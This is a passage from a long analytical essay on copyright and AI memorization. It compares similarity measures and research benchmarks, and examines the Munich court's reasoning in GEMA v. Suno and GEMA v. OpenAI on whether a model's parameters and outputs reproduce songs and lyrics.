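Some copying is too slight to matter under any of these tests, but even a short excerpt can matter if it is important. *The Nation* printed between 300 and 400 words of President Ford's own prose from a manuscript of about 200,000 words, and the Supreme Court ruled against the magazine, partly because those words were the heart of the book.

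### Word counts in the law

The figure of 11 words comes up repeatedly in European discussions, and people often give it more authority than it has. It comes from a case about Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company that scanned newspapers for its customers' keywords and stored each keyword with the five words on either side. In 2009 the European Union's Court of Justice held that storing such an extract could count as reproducing part of an article, provided the words expressed the author's own intellectual creation, and left the Danish courts to decide whether they did. Eleven words was the length of Infopaq's extracts, and the court didn't say that 11 words always infringe or that 10 never do.

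The second number is 160 characters, roughly 25 to 30 English words. It comes from a 2021 German law on platforms that host users' uploads. If an upload combines less than half of somebody's work with other material, and uses no more than 160 characters of text or 15 seconds of audio or film, the law presumes that the use is legal. The platform then generally can't block it automatically, but the rights holder can still complain and rebut the presumption. Legislators needed a number because software makes the first decision and can't judge creativity.

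No general word count decides infringement in the United States, England or Germany. The 50-token convention in machine learning doesn't set a legal threshold either, because a match of that length can consist of words that no one owns.

### What the measures capture

Most measures that researchers use on models count shared words in some way, but they can disagree sharply even about a single sentence. The next table compares an invented original, "The old man counted the boats before he counted his sons," with four altered versions. The last column gives the share of the original's words that survive in the same order, even if other words come between them.

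| Altered version | Longest shared run | Edits needed | Words kept in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old man counted the boats before he counted his daughters | 10 words | 1 | 91% |
| The old man slowly counted boats before he counted his sons | 6 words | 2 | 91% |
| Before he counted his sons, the old man counted the boats | 6 words | 10 | 55% |
| He checked every boat, then his boys | 1 word | 10 | 18% |

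The longest shared run is the strictest measure. A long run is excellent evidence of copying, and it captures the exact wording that even a thin copyright protects. But one inserted word can cut the run almost in half. Edit distance allows for small changes, so Cooper and colleagues could use it to find near-verbatim copies that exact matching had missed. However, it gives the same score to the third version, which reuses every word of the original, and the fourth, which keeps hardly any.

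The last column, subsequence overlap, is the basis of the common score ROUGE-L. It still finds a match when words have been inserted, but it also counts scattered words such as "he" and "his". None of these measures distinguishes the striking part of the sentence, an old man who counts his boats before his sons, from its grammar.

A low score on such a measure doesn't show that an output is lawful. Ahmed and colleagues accept that their measure may miss genuine extraction, because they wanted to be sure it excluded short coincidental matches.

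Embedding similarity uses a model to convert each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and then measures how close the lists are. This would probably catch the paraphrase about the boats. But it would also rate two reporters' independent accounts of the same fire as similar, because shared facts and ideas raise the score as well as shared expression.

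A raw score of this kind needs a baseline. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a study of machine-made images, measures how often an AI image is more similar to a human work than human works normally are to each other. It also checks individual outputs, because a system that was original 99% of the time and regurgitated 1% of the time would look fine on average. *AMCR* (2025), another system for images, treats any similarity above a fixed score as infringement. That rule can't account for a licence or an expired copyright.

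### Measuring stolen plots

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the copying that these scores miss. To test literal copying, they gave models 200 words from a novel and checked whether their next 50 words scored above 0.8 on ROUGE-L. To test copying of plots and characters, they gave models the beginning of a story based on an event in one of 118 novels and asked for an original continuation. Software then compared the continuation with about 20 events and the character names from CliffsNotes study guides. A story counted as copying if it passed a threshold of five shared events or three shared characters, excluding characters named in the prompt.

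| Model | Near-verbatim text | Shared events | Shared characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, with a filter on copied word sequences | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The filter stopped the model from completing any word sequence found in the protected books. It nearly eliminated literal copying but barely reduced the copying of events or characters. GPT-4 Turbo also copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more plot. A developer who tested only for matching words would have seen a clear improvement in both cases.

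It is much less clear how much of this would be unlawful. When people checked a sample of the events the software had flagged, about a third weren't in the stories. The character test looks for matching names, but copyright doesn't protect a first name such as Tom or Sam. The study also had no negative control, such as the same test on novels published after the models were trained, so some of the overlap may come from the prompts and from ordinary storytelling. Chen and colleagues say that nobody should draw legal conclusions from their results.

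Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, use a language model to judge similarity. It compares two texts on writing style, narrative voice, character, plot and other features, and separately considers exceptions such as parody and quotation. They tested it on Llama 3.2 models before and after extra training on translated Dutch literature. The models' output showed some stylistic similarity to the books even before that training. Unless the books were in the models' original training data, that similarity is a false positive, much like the baseline in an extraction study. Scoring style is also questionable because European copyright, like American copyright, generally doesn't protect it. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement.

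### Four hard examples

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of *Frankenstein*, which is overwhelming evidence of memorization, but no one can sue over it because the book is in the public domain. Whether a book is in the public domain can depend on the country, though. The same model also reproduced nearly all of Orwell's *1984*. Orwell died in January 1950, so the copyright expired at the end of 2020 in England and Germany, but the American copyright lasts until the end of 2044. The same output could therefore infringe in New York and be free to use in London, even though its similarity scores wouldn't change.

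A memorized software licence is a little harder. These licences are long, appear on an enormous number of web pages, and are easy to extract, so they score high on every test of memorization. Some are probably creative enough for copyright, but the GNU General Public License, one of the best known, begins with a notice that lets anyone copy it verbatim. Short licences may also fall under the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a company had used wording very similar to another's sweepstakes rules, and the court refused to protect the rules because there were so few ways to write them. A licence that only disclaims liability might be refused protection for the same reason.

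Suppose a chatbot retells a recent novel scene by scene, with the same characters but in entirely new sentences. Measures based on wording would detect almost no copying, but a court might well find that the chatbot had copied the novel. Learned Hand, the judge in Jerome Kern's case, wrote in *Nichols v. Universal* (1930) that copyright can't be limited to the literal text, or a plagiarist would escape "by immaterial variations". He added that as someone describes a play in more and more general terms, leaving out more of its incidents, the description eventually becomes an idea that anyone may use. The play and film in that case both had a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry, and Hand found that similarity too general to protect.

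The retold novel is far more specific. In 1993 the Second Circuit held that a book with detailed summaries of *Twin Peaks* episodes infringed the television series. Counting shared events, as *CopyBench* does, is at least a suitable kind of measurement for such a case. But five shared events may all be clichés, and a single unusual one may matter more. Hand's real difficulty was judging how general a shared event is, and nobody has found a way to measure that.

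The last example is a single invented lyric, "the moon owes my landlord rent". Its six words are far below the usual minimum for extraction, and it would barely raise an output's coverage score, yet a listener would notice it at once. An American court might dismiss it as a short phrase or find that it was the heart of the song, depending on how the rest of the song used it. A European court would ask whether six words can express the author's own creation. A commonplace line is easier to decide. American courts refused to protect the lyric "holla back" after the defendants found it in more than 30 contemporary songs.

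If a search finds no earlier uses of the moon line, the match is better evidence of copying, and the line is more likely to be original enough to protect. A researcher could also estimate the line's probability under a model that wasn't trained on the song. But a low probability shows only that the line is unusual, which is also true of random gibberish.

### Turning the test into a formula

Scheffler and colleagues made the most careful attempt to define substantial similarity mathematically. Their idea is to measure how much easier it is to produce the later work with the earlier one to hand. Let *x* be the earlier work and *y* the later one. Let *b* be background that everybody may use for free, including facts, public-domain works and the unprotected parts of *x* and *y*. Then

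$$\text{similarity} = K(y \mid b) - K(y \mid b, x)$$

where *K* is the cost of the cheapest computer program that outputs *y* from the material after the bar. The cost is the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. The charge for running time is there so that a tiny program can't win by trying every possible text until it finds the right one.

Suppose *y* is a 50-word passage from a novel of 100,000 words. At about 11.8 bits per word, an estimate from the mathematician Claude Shannon, a program without the novel needs roughly 590 bits to spell out the passage. A program with the novel needs about 17 bits for the starting word, 6 for the length and a short instruction to copy, so having the novel saves more than 500 bits. In *Feist*, both programs could use the facts freely and would have to pick the same listings from them, so having Rural's phone directory would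 save almost nothing.

This formula improves on edit distance. Shuffling a novel's paragraphs or translating it by machine changes almost every position in the text, but a short program can do either, so the measured similarity stays high. The formula also handles the first two hard examples, because *Frankenstein* and a standard licence would both belong to the free background, and copying them would score zero.

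But they score zero only because people have already decided that they are free to use. Scheffler and colleagues leave that step to the court, and the two sides must agree on the background before anyone calculates anything. In most disputes over plots or melodies, they disagree about the background. A defendant could also try to hide *y* in the background, for instance by splitting it into two random-looking strings that add up to it. Scheffler and colleagues rely on the other side to object.

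The formula also has mathematical limits. No algorithm can compute *K* in general, so the proposal is for each side to submit its own best program and for the court to compare the two costs. The result becomes unreliable when both costs are large, as they would be for a whole novel retold in new words, so the plaintiff would have to narrow the claim to a smaller part. The formula gives no cutoff, so judges would have to decide how many bits are too many. The six-word lyric would save at most about 70 bits, and no one knows whether that is too many.

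A language model could roughly estimate how many bits it takes to encode *y*, because the probability it assigns to a text converts directly into bits. A researcher would measure *y* once with only the background in the prompt and once with *x* added. The model must not have memorized either work, though, or it would give *y* a high probability both times and the comparison would not reveal the copying.

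Scheffler and colleagues say their results agree with landmark rulings, but all six rulings they work through in detail favored the defendant on the disputed point, so the comparison doesn't test whether the formula can identify an infringement. In the software case, they assume that the two programs have about the same description length because the court had already found no protected similarity. The formula also can't distinguish copying from coincidence. It would give the highest possible score to the identical poems that two poets write independently in *Feist*'s hypothetical.

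Other researchers have avoided defining substantial similarity. Cohen treats it as a decision from outside the mathematics and says that a precise definition is "perhaps impossible". In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that similar outputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, because developers also make copies when they prepare training data, and fair use may excuse a close match. They would rather have courts examine how developers train their models.

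Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose replacing similarity with a rule that an output infringes a work if the system could not have generated that output without the work in its training data. They prove that the rule's effect depends on how often people create extreme outliers. If outliers are rare enough, dependence on any single work eventually disappears as the body of work grows, and the rule stops restricting AI, but if outliers are common, the rule can restrict AI indefinitely.

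The proposal tests for copying but drops the question of whether copyright protects what was copied. Like counterfactual memorization, it has trouble with widely quoted songs, and it could give a newspaper control over a fact that no one else had reported.

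## Music models: melody, recording and GEMA v. Suno

Most measures of copying in text count shared words, which works because a model that copies a sentence has to use the same words. But a model can copy a tune without using any of the same sounds. If a brass band and a children's choir perform "Happy Birthday" in different keys and at different speeds, listeners will recognize the tune in both, although the recordings have almost no sounds in common.

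Song generators usually learn from recordings rather than sheet music. According to the Munich judgment in GEMA v. Suno (LG München I, 2026), software cuts each recording into slices of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and turns each slice into a token that encodes properties such as loudness and tone colour. If the trained model generates the same tune one tone higher or in a different voice, most of those tokens change. A search for matching tokens can therefore find nothing even when any listener would hear the same song. Such a search mainly tests whether the model copied the recording, so testing whether it copied the composition requires comparing the melodies.

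### Harrison's song as a test case

George Harrison's case is a convenient test of both approaches because Owen wrote the two melodies down as note names that describe each note's position in the key rather than its pitch. Motif A, sol-mi-re, is G–E–D in the key of C and B–G♯–F♯ in the key of E. Those two versions share no notes, but both fall by three semitones and then by two. Comparing the names therefore ignores key, tempo, voice and instrument.

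| Song | Notes in motif A | Notes in motif B | Grace note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He's So Fine" | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 1 | 33 |
| "My Sweet Lord", before its transitional passage | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 | 28 |

In these counts, the judge left out the small changes in each song to fit its words, and the interjections ("dulang" in one, "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" in the other) that fill the same gaps.

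All 28 notes of "My Sweet Lord" match the first 28 notes of "He's So Fine" in order, so a melody comparison would flag the pair. An audio comparison would almost certainly miss it, because the Chiffons' recording and Billy Preston's have different words, voices and instruments. A 50-note minimum, adapted from text research, would also miss it, even if Harrison had copied the whole 33-note pattern.

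Applying the 50-token minimum to audio tokens doesn't help identify copied melodies. Fifty audio tokens last between half a second and two and a half seconds. An exact match that long might be good evidence that a model reproduced a recording, but exact matching can't show whether a new performance uses an old tune.

The longest shared run is also sensitive to small changes. Harrison's own recording leaves out the grace note, which shortens the run from 28 notes to 21. Edit distance is less affected because it counts the missing note as a single change.

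A match of 28 notes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the melody consists of two short phrases that repeat. Suppose a composer working independently had an even chance of choosing each note that the Chiffons sang. Twenty-eight separate choices would all match about once in 268 million attempts. But the two phrases contain only eight notes in total, and eight choices would all match about once in 256 attempts. The composer would then only have to repeat the phrases the same number of times and add the same ornament. This is presumably why the judge relied on the pattern of repetition and the grace note and treated the phrases as common. A measure of melodic similarity needs a baseline from unrelated songs for the same reason that Ronald Selle's expert needed one.

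### What researchers have found in music generators

The developers of six music generators have published checks for memorization, but they didn't all look for the same thing. According to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), their methods include searching for matching audio tokens, comparing audio embeddings, and using representations designed to identify a work across different performances. Finding no matching tokens shows that a system rarely replays its training recordings, at least under the prompts tested, but the system might still often reproduce other people's melodies.

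*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* tests which methods work for detecting copies. It uses several of them to flag suspicious outputs, has people listen to confirm the real copies, and then measures how well each method detects the confirmed cases. The design is sensible, but listeners never hear a copy that every method misses, so the comparison can't reveal blind spots that all the methods share.

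The early studies mostly concerned recordings. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) describes tests from 2023 in which MusicGen, a model that generates music from a text description, was given samples of its training audio and reproduced exact or near-exact fragments. This kind of test is like giving a language model half a passage and asking for the rest, and it has the same limitations.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) summarizes two findings from a 2024 study of audio diffusion models by Dimitrios Bralios and colleagues. The models memorized more when their training sets were smaller, and comparing spectrograms, which chart a sound's energy at each frequency over time, detected copies more reliably than comparing embeddings. Spectrogram comparison is useful for finding repeated sounds but less useful for finding a transposed melody, because changing the key moves every frequency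 on the chart.

MiRA, a set of similarity metrics also from 2024, requires only a model's output and a set of reference recordings, so an outsider can use it on a commercial product. Some of its metrics compare embeddings that summarize a whole clip. Two unrelated disco tracks probably score fairly high on these metrics because they share a beat and instruments. Text embeddings have the same problem with two news reports of the same fire.

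Epple and colleagues hid inaudible watermarks in training audio and found that the watermarks reliably reappeared in the model's output. A model can therefore pass on details of a recording that no listener would notice. Harrison's copying, by contrast, is noticeable to listeners but does not show up in an audio comparison.

The newest work focuses more on whole songs. The developers of YuE, an open model that turns lyrics into songs, are among the few who published a memorization analysis with a major release. They used ByteCover2, a system for recognizing cover versions, which suits the problem much better than token matching. But *Bob's Confetti* notes that they analyzed only the top 1% of matches. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) reports that giving YuE the exact lyrics of a song can make it reproduce the song. An audit based on ordinary prompts could easily miss this.

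Developers can also reduce copying during generation. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) steered an open text-to-audio model away from memorized content as it generated sound, which reduced replication. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, so it makes regurgitation less likely without removing what the model memorized. GEMA argued in court that Suno's safeguards have the same limitation.

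### The case against Suno

GEMA is a German collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. Suno is an American company whose service turns a prompt into a finished song within seconds. On 31 July 2026 the Munich I Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour in a case about versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's system and six well-known works.

GEMA claimed rights only in the music, not in the lyrics or the original recordings, so the case concerned the kind of copying that token matching tends to miss.

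Access was easy to prove because Suno did not dispute that it had trained on all six works, as part of a collection of millions of complete recordings. It had taken them from YouTube by getting round the rolling cipher, which hides the address of the media file to prevent downloads.

To produce the evidence, GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style. They specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times for each song and submitted one output per song to the court.

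| Song | Style requested | Identical prompts | What the judges heard in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | Same key and tempo, nearly identical chorus melody |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | An exact counterpart for every note of the verse |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | Chorus almost unchanged, simpler bass, different string parts |
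| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | Nearly identical verse and chorus over a beat twice as fast |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | Same rhythm throughout the vocal sections, chorus melody partly different |
| "Mambo No. 5", chorus only | Latino pop | 4 | Largely the same melody, with some notes a semitone low |

### What the judges listened for

The judges played all the recordings at a hearing on 9 March 2026. They also read the scores, relying mainly on transcriptions from GEMA's expert. Suno's transcriptions contradicted these only at a few points. Suno asked for an independent expert to decide whether the originals were recognizable. The judges refused, because the test depends on how an average listener hears the music and they considered themselves average listeners.

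The judges looked for creative elements that reflected the composer's own choices and asked whether those elements were recognizable in the output. The American test differs slightly, because it asks whether the two songs make the same overall impression. In both "Atemlos" and Suno's version, for example, the phrases keep ending on G-sharp minor where a listener would expect the home chord of B major, and the tune rises through four distinct sections.

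"Forever Young" shows why this worked better than matching sound. The original has a slow, half-time feel, while Suno's version doubles the beat. Suno's introduction is longer, so every section starts about 15 seconds later, and the closing trumpet solo is missing. Yet the melody differs by a single minor note in one part of the verse, and in the chorus by one note that stays where the original falls. The judges called both differences barely noticeable.

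The judges also had to decide which parts of the songs were protected by copyright. Part of the verse of "Rasputin" closely resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim", so they found the song original in how it joined that material to a new chorus. "Mambo No. 5" borrows a riff from a 1949 recording by Pérez Prado. The judges dismissed the riff as generic but protected the new vocal part. Suno also cited Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World" as forerunners of "Forever Young", but the judges found no resemblance that mattered for copyright.

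The comparison is careful and probably right for most of the songs, but it has no baseline. The judges compared each output only with the song that GEMA said it copied. They did not ask how many recognizable elements an average listener would find in common between a machine-made synth-pop song and some other 1980s hit.

### From the output to the model

Nobody opened Suno's model to look for the songs. The judges inferred that the model had memorized them, and the inference ran roughly as follows:

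1. Research shows that generative models can memorize training data, including music. The judges cited *Bob's Confetti* for the finding that Suno's model is especially prone to it.
2. Where the training data is known, an output that closely matches it is evidence of memorization, provided the output is complex enough and the prompt didn't dictate it.
3. Suno trained on all six songs, and the outputs recognizably contain them.
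4. The prompts left the music open.
5. The outputs are too long, too complex and too similar to the originals to be coincidences.
6. Suno offered no plausible alternative explanation.

The judges therefore considered coincidence, but only in a few lines, and added that Suno had not itself blamed chance. They did not discuss double creation by name in their reasons on German law. It is hard to see how Suno could have relied on it in the ordinary sense, since its model had been trained on each of the songs. Suno would have had to argue that the model would have written the same tunes without that training. The closest it came was to argue that the similarities were due to the prompts and general statistical patterns.

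The passage on coincidence contains a slip. It rules out chance as the reason the output reproduced the *lyrics*, but GEMA's prompts supplied the lyrics, and the case was about the music. The reasoning works if one reads "music" instead.

Suno objected that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The judges rightly rejected this, replying that GEMA had never claimed the model stored everything and that only these six songs mattered. Suno also asked why the model would have memorized these six in particular. The judges didn't require GEMA to explain this, though Suno itself had told them that training data can contain several versions of a work, which strengthens the link between the work's lyrics and its musical features.

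The judges also refused to appoint an expert on whether the model had memorized the songs. They treated part of the question as legal and faulted Suno for not engaging properly with the research that GEMA had filed. The refusal is the weakest step in the judgment, because whether a model would produce these melodies without having learned them is a factual question. An expert could have tested it without seeing the model's parameters.

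### What the lyrics gave away

The lyrics in GEMA's prompts identify the song, so they can lead a model to reproduce what it has memorized, as a quotation from a novel can. The inference that the model memorized the melody still holds, because the prompts contained no notes and the melody had to come from the model.

Suno argued that the words forced the result, because the number of syllables and the stresses dictate the melody's rhythm and shape. The judges answered that a lyric affects where stresses fall and how long some notes last, but doesn't fix the pitches, chords, tempo or metre. The same words can become a slow ballad or a dance track. Harrison's experts made the converse argument at his trial, attributing the differences between the two songs to their different words, but Owen thought these differences didn't change the underlying tune. A group called the Belmonts recorded "My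 Sweet Lord" and sang words from both songs to its tune.

The judges are right about pitch but were too quick to rely on rhythm. If two composers set the same line of words to a disco beat, they will agree on rhythm much more often than on melody, so a shared rhythm is weaker evidence when the prompt contains the lyrics. This hardly matters for "Atemlos", "Big in Japan" or "Forever Young", where the pitches match almost note for note, but it matters more for "Rasputin". Suno's chorus follows the original rhythm exactly but changes the key and only partly follows the tune. The judges said that the identical rhythm at times made up for the differences in melody, which gives the most weight to the feature that the prompt did most to determine. In the verse of "Daddy Cool", the answering phrase also has the same rhythm as the original but not all the same notes.

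A negative control would have shown how much the lyrics contribute. One could take songs released after Suno's training ended, enter their lyrics, titles and styles in the same way, and see how close the best output comes to the real melody. If the model never gets close, the lyrics explain very little. A second test could enter new lyrics under the title "Forever Young" to see whether the title and style alone reproduce the tune.

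GEMA's test also doesn't show whether Suno would ever give the melody of "Atemlos" to somebody who asked for an original Schlager song, which would be closer to what happened to Harrison.

Entering famous lyrics into Suno is not unusual. Suno said that doing so breached its terms of use and was not normal behaviour, but the judges pointed to YouTube tutorials on making covers with Suno, and to a Reddit user who was surprised in February 2025 to get an error message after entering original lyrics. Suno told the court that it had installed a filter against copyrighted lyrics. GEMA replied that the filter wasn't there when it sued.

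### What 176 attempts show

The attempt counts show the size of the pool GEMA chose from, not its success rate. Suno produces two recordings for each prompt, so the 338 prompts in the case should have yielded 676 recordings, including 352 from the 176 prompts for "Atemlos". For each song, GEMA submitted the recording that it thought showed the infringement most strikingly. It said that the others infringed too, but Suno disputed this, and GEMA never gave the court the other outputs. The true rate for "Atemlos" could therefore be anything from one recording in 352 to most of them.

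One clear reproduction is enough to prove that the model memorized the song. The judges also rejected Suno's claim that GEMA had provoked the result, because repeating an identical prompt doesn't change the model's probabilities or push it towards any particular song. They were right about the model, but choosing the best of 352 recordings affects the evidence, because more attempts mean more chances of a coincidental resemblance.

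How much this matters depends on the length of the match. Suppose again that a model with no memory of a song had an even chance of getting each note right. Over 352 attempts, the chance of matching a 28-note melody without repeated phrases at least once is about 1 in 760,000, while the chance for an eight-note phrase is about 75%. The objection therefore fails for the long melodies of "Atemlos" and "Big in Japan", even though they took the most attempts. It is strongest for "Mambo No. 5", whose chorus consists mainly of one two-bar motif and two variants. But GEMA entered only four prompts for that song, and the chance of a given eight-note phrase appearing by luck in eight recordings is only about 3%. The even chance is a made-up figure, and a real model familiar with pop melodies could do better or worse.

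GEMA lost one of its claims because of the counts. It argued that Suno made the songs available to the public, which in German law means that people can get access to a work from a place and at a time of their choosing. The judges held that a user who may need up to 176 identical prompts can't get the song whenever they like. GEMA could have tried to show that success was more common, but it had not filed the other outputs. It won instead on a broader, unnamed right of communication to the public. Suno had 2.2 million visitors in a single month of 2024, so the judges reasoned that the songs reached a public even if only one prompt in 4 or one in 176 succeeded.

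These two conclusions can be reconciled. At one success in 176 prompts, a user needs 122 prompts for a 50% chance of getting the song. Suno's $10 monthly subscription covers 500 recordings, or 250 prompts, which would give a 76% chance. Few people would do this when they can stream the original. But if 10,000 people each entered the lyrics once, about 57 of them would receive the song.

### The other rulings

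The judges held that the memorized songs were copies in the legal sense, located on the servers in Germany that store the model. Suno objected that the parameters contain no identifiable song and that there is no "parameter player" to read one out. The judges replied that Suno's generator makes the songs audible. They compared the parameters to an MP3 file, which discards detail that people can't hear, and to a type of JPEG image that scatters its information through the file. Suno also relied on a European case that denied copyright to the taste of a cheese because nobody can define a taste precisely, but the judges replied that this dispute was about music.

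They found that the text-and-data-mining exception didn't help Suno because, in their view, it covers the copies a developer makes to prepare material for analysis, but not copies that stay in the finished model. Suno would have lost this point anyway, because it had got round YouTube's protection and so lacked lawful access.

Suno was also responsible for the outputs. The judges thought that a user who provokes a copy with leading prompts might be the one responsible for it, but that GEMA's prompts had left the musical content to the model. German law requires fault as well as infringement for damages. The judges found at least negligence, because specialists had known about memorization since the GPT-2 extraction study of 2021.

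More unusually, the court ruled on copying that took place entirely in the United States. A German statute lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. Legislators had in mind concert promoters who travel from town to town, but the judges extended the statute to a company that trains its model in one country and offers it in another. They then applied American law to the training copies. Suno argued that training was fair use and cited the 2025 rulings in the Anthropic and Meta cases. GEMA answered that Suno's songs competed directly with the originals. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges spent 30 pages on fair use and found infringement.

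The order forbids Suno to copy the six works in the United States to train a music model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order may be hard to enforce there. The judges distinguished the power to decide a case about foreign conduct from the power to enforce the decision abroad, which depends on the other country's consent. Their reading of fair use doesn't bind American courts.

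Suno must disclose its revenue and pay damages, in an amount still to be determined, for four of the six songs. For "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", GEMA obtained just the prohibition, because it had the agreement of only two of the three co-writers.

The judgment was not yet final when issued, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. It is unclear whether Suno has appealed. GEMA's earlier victory over OpenAI in the same court, in a case about song lyrics, was then under appeal.

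## Is a memorized work stored in the model a copy?

Bright Tunes sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord", the song he released. The court found that it infringed "He's So Fine" but did not consider whether Harrison's memory of that song was also a copy. If a memory counted as a copy, he would have infringed before writing anything, and so would everyone else who remembered the record. The Munich judges, however, held that the parameters of Suno's model infringed, as well as its songs. In 2025 they had also held that the parameters of OpenAI's language models infringed, in a case about nine song lyrics.

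Whether a model contains a copy of a work matters most when nobody has used the model to copy anything. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model contains a copy of a novel, the developer infringed by making the model, and a company that downloads it to a server makes another copy, though fair use might excuse both. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* adds that if courts accept training as lawful, the rights holder's next best claim is that the trained model is an infringing copy.

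### Like a memory or like a file?

American law defines copies as material objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", with or without a machine. An MP3 file qualifies. A model's parameters have something in common with the file and something in common with Harrison's memory:

| | Harrison's memory | A model's parameters | An MP3 file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people duplicate it exactly? | No | Yes | Yes |
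| Can anyone point to the part that holds the work? | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Does it give back the work accurately? | Sometimes | For some works | Yes |

A model does resemble human memory, because even the people who build it usually can't say where a given piece of information sits in its parameters. But unlike a songwriter's memory, a model is also a file that people sell, copy and send to other countries.

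The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison but point out that some parts of the picture are much sharper than others. In 2022 the chief executive of Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, said the company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That averages one or two bytes per image, too little for the model to hold most of them, yet researchers have extracted some of its training images. Because the average is misleading, the question of whether the model contains a copy should be answered work by work.

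### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA's nine lyrics included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and three songs by Rolf Zuckowski. The judgment of 11 November 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), records as undisputed that OpenAI had trained on all nine. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

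GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. They turned off web search in the custom chatbots they used, and no search took place in any of the chats. The chatbots' instructions, however, described them as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly. ChatGPT reproduced five of the lyrics largely intact. The other four were partly right and partly invented. For "36 Grad", the model gave the 25-word chorus word for word and then made up a verse. For "Männer", it got the first four lines (15 words) right.

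OpenAI argued that the parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. It said that every earlier storage technology had some identifiable piece of data that represented the work, and that a language model has none. The probability of a particular string of words arises only when the model processes a prompt.

OpenAI also disputed that a model's output proves it stored the text. German courts can treat a fact as proved on first appearance if a rule of experience establishes that events typically happen that way. GEMA proposed the rule that if somebody feeds a text into a system and the system later returns it, the system must have stored it. OpenAI answered that no such rule exists.

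The judges weighed the evidence in the ordinary way and were convinced that the lyrics were in the model. The training data was known, simple prompts produced the lyrics, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. The judges later relied on the same kinds of evidence in the Suno case.

OpenAI had also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs. To show how a user can steer a chatbot, it gave the model a riddle of thirteen small tasks, each with a one-word answer, such as another word for "out of breath" or six times six. Put together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges thought this helped GEMA, and they were right, because the riddle gave clues to every word, while GEMA's questions gave little more than a title.

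The proof of memorization is good for the passages the model reproduced correctly. The verse it invented for "36 Grad" is an accidental negative control, because it shows what the model writes when it hasn't memorized the words. "Männer" is the hardest case, since 15 words is far below the usual minimum for extraction and four of them are the title. But if a model that had never seen the song had a one-in-five chance of getting each of the other eleven words right, it would write all four lines correctly only about once in 49 million attempts. The one-in-five figure is made up, but coincidence would be unlikely even if the chance were much higher.

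This evidence does not support the judges' statement that the model had taken over the lyrics completely. GEMA claimed that the model contained the full texts and that random sampling had caused the mistakes. That may be true, but an invented verse is not evidence that the model memorized the real one. The obvious way to check would have been to look at the token probabilities for the missing verses, but nobody reported them.

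### Why the Munich judges called it a copy

In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The judges thought it was enough that the model's parameters enable it to generate probable token sequences that recognizably reproduce the lyrics. They did not decide how memorization works, or whether to call it "storing" or, as OpenAI preferred, "reflecting".

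The judges also held that a work can be present in a model as a copy even if getting it out requires special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. Academics were divided on this point, and the judges acknowledged a commentary with the opposite view.

Once the court found that the model contained copies, it quickly rejected OpenAI's other defences. The text-and-data-mining exception didn't help, for the same reason as in the Suno case. OpenAI had called regurgitation a "rare bug", so it could hardly argue that it had made the copies for analysis. The judges added that if developers can't prevent memorization, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. That conclusion could affect far more than nine songs, and it seems too broad, because a developer can't know in advance which works a model will memorize.

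OpenAI also argued that the rules for double creation by humans shouldn't apply to a machine that generates text in an entirely new way. The judges replied that a model reproducing memorized lyrics has not created them independently.

The order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models or its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI said this would force it to shut down its service in Germany, and asked for six months to adjust. The judges refused because GEMA had sent its warning letter a year earlier and OpenAI said a new model takes six months to train. OpenAI could also buy a licence.

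Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticizes the court for inferring a copy from fragments such as the 25-word chorus. He wants evidence that extraction is repeatable, measurements of token probabilities, and proof of economic harm. The first two requests are reasonable. GEMA filed further outputs for every song, but OpenAI said they were inconsistent, and the judgment gives no success rate. Harm seems to belong to a later stage, when a court considers exceptions or damages.

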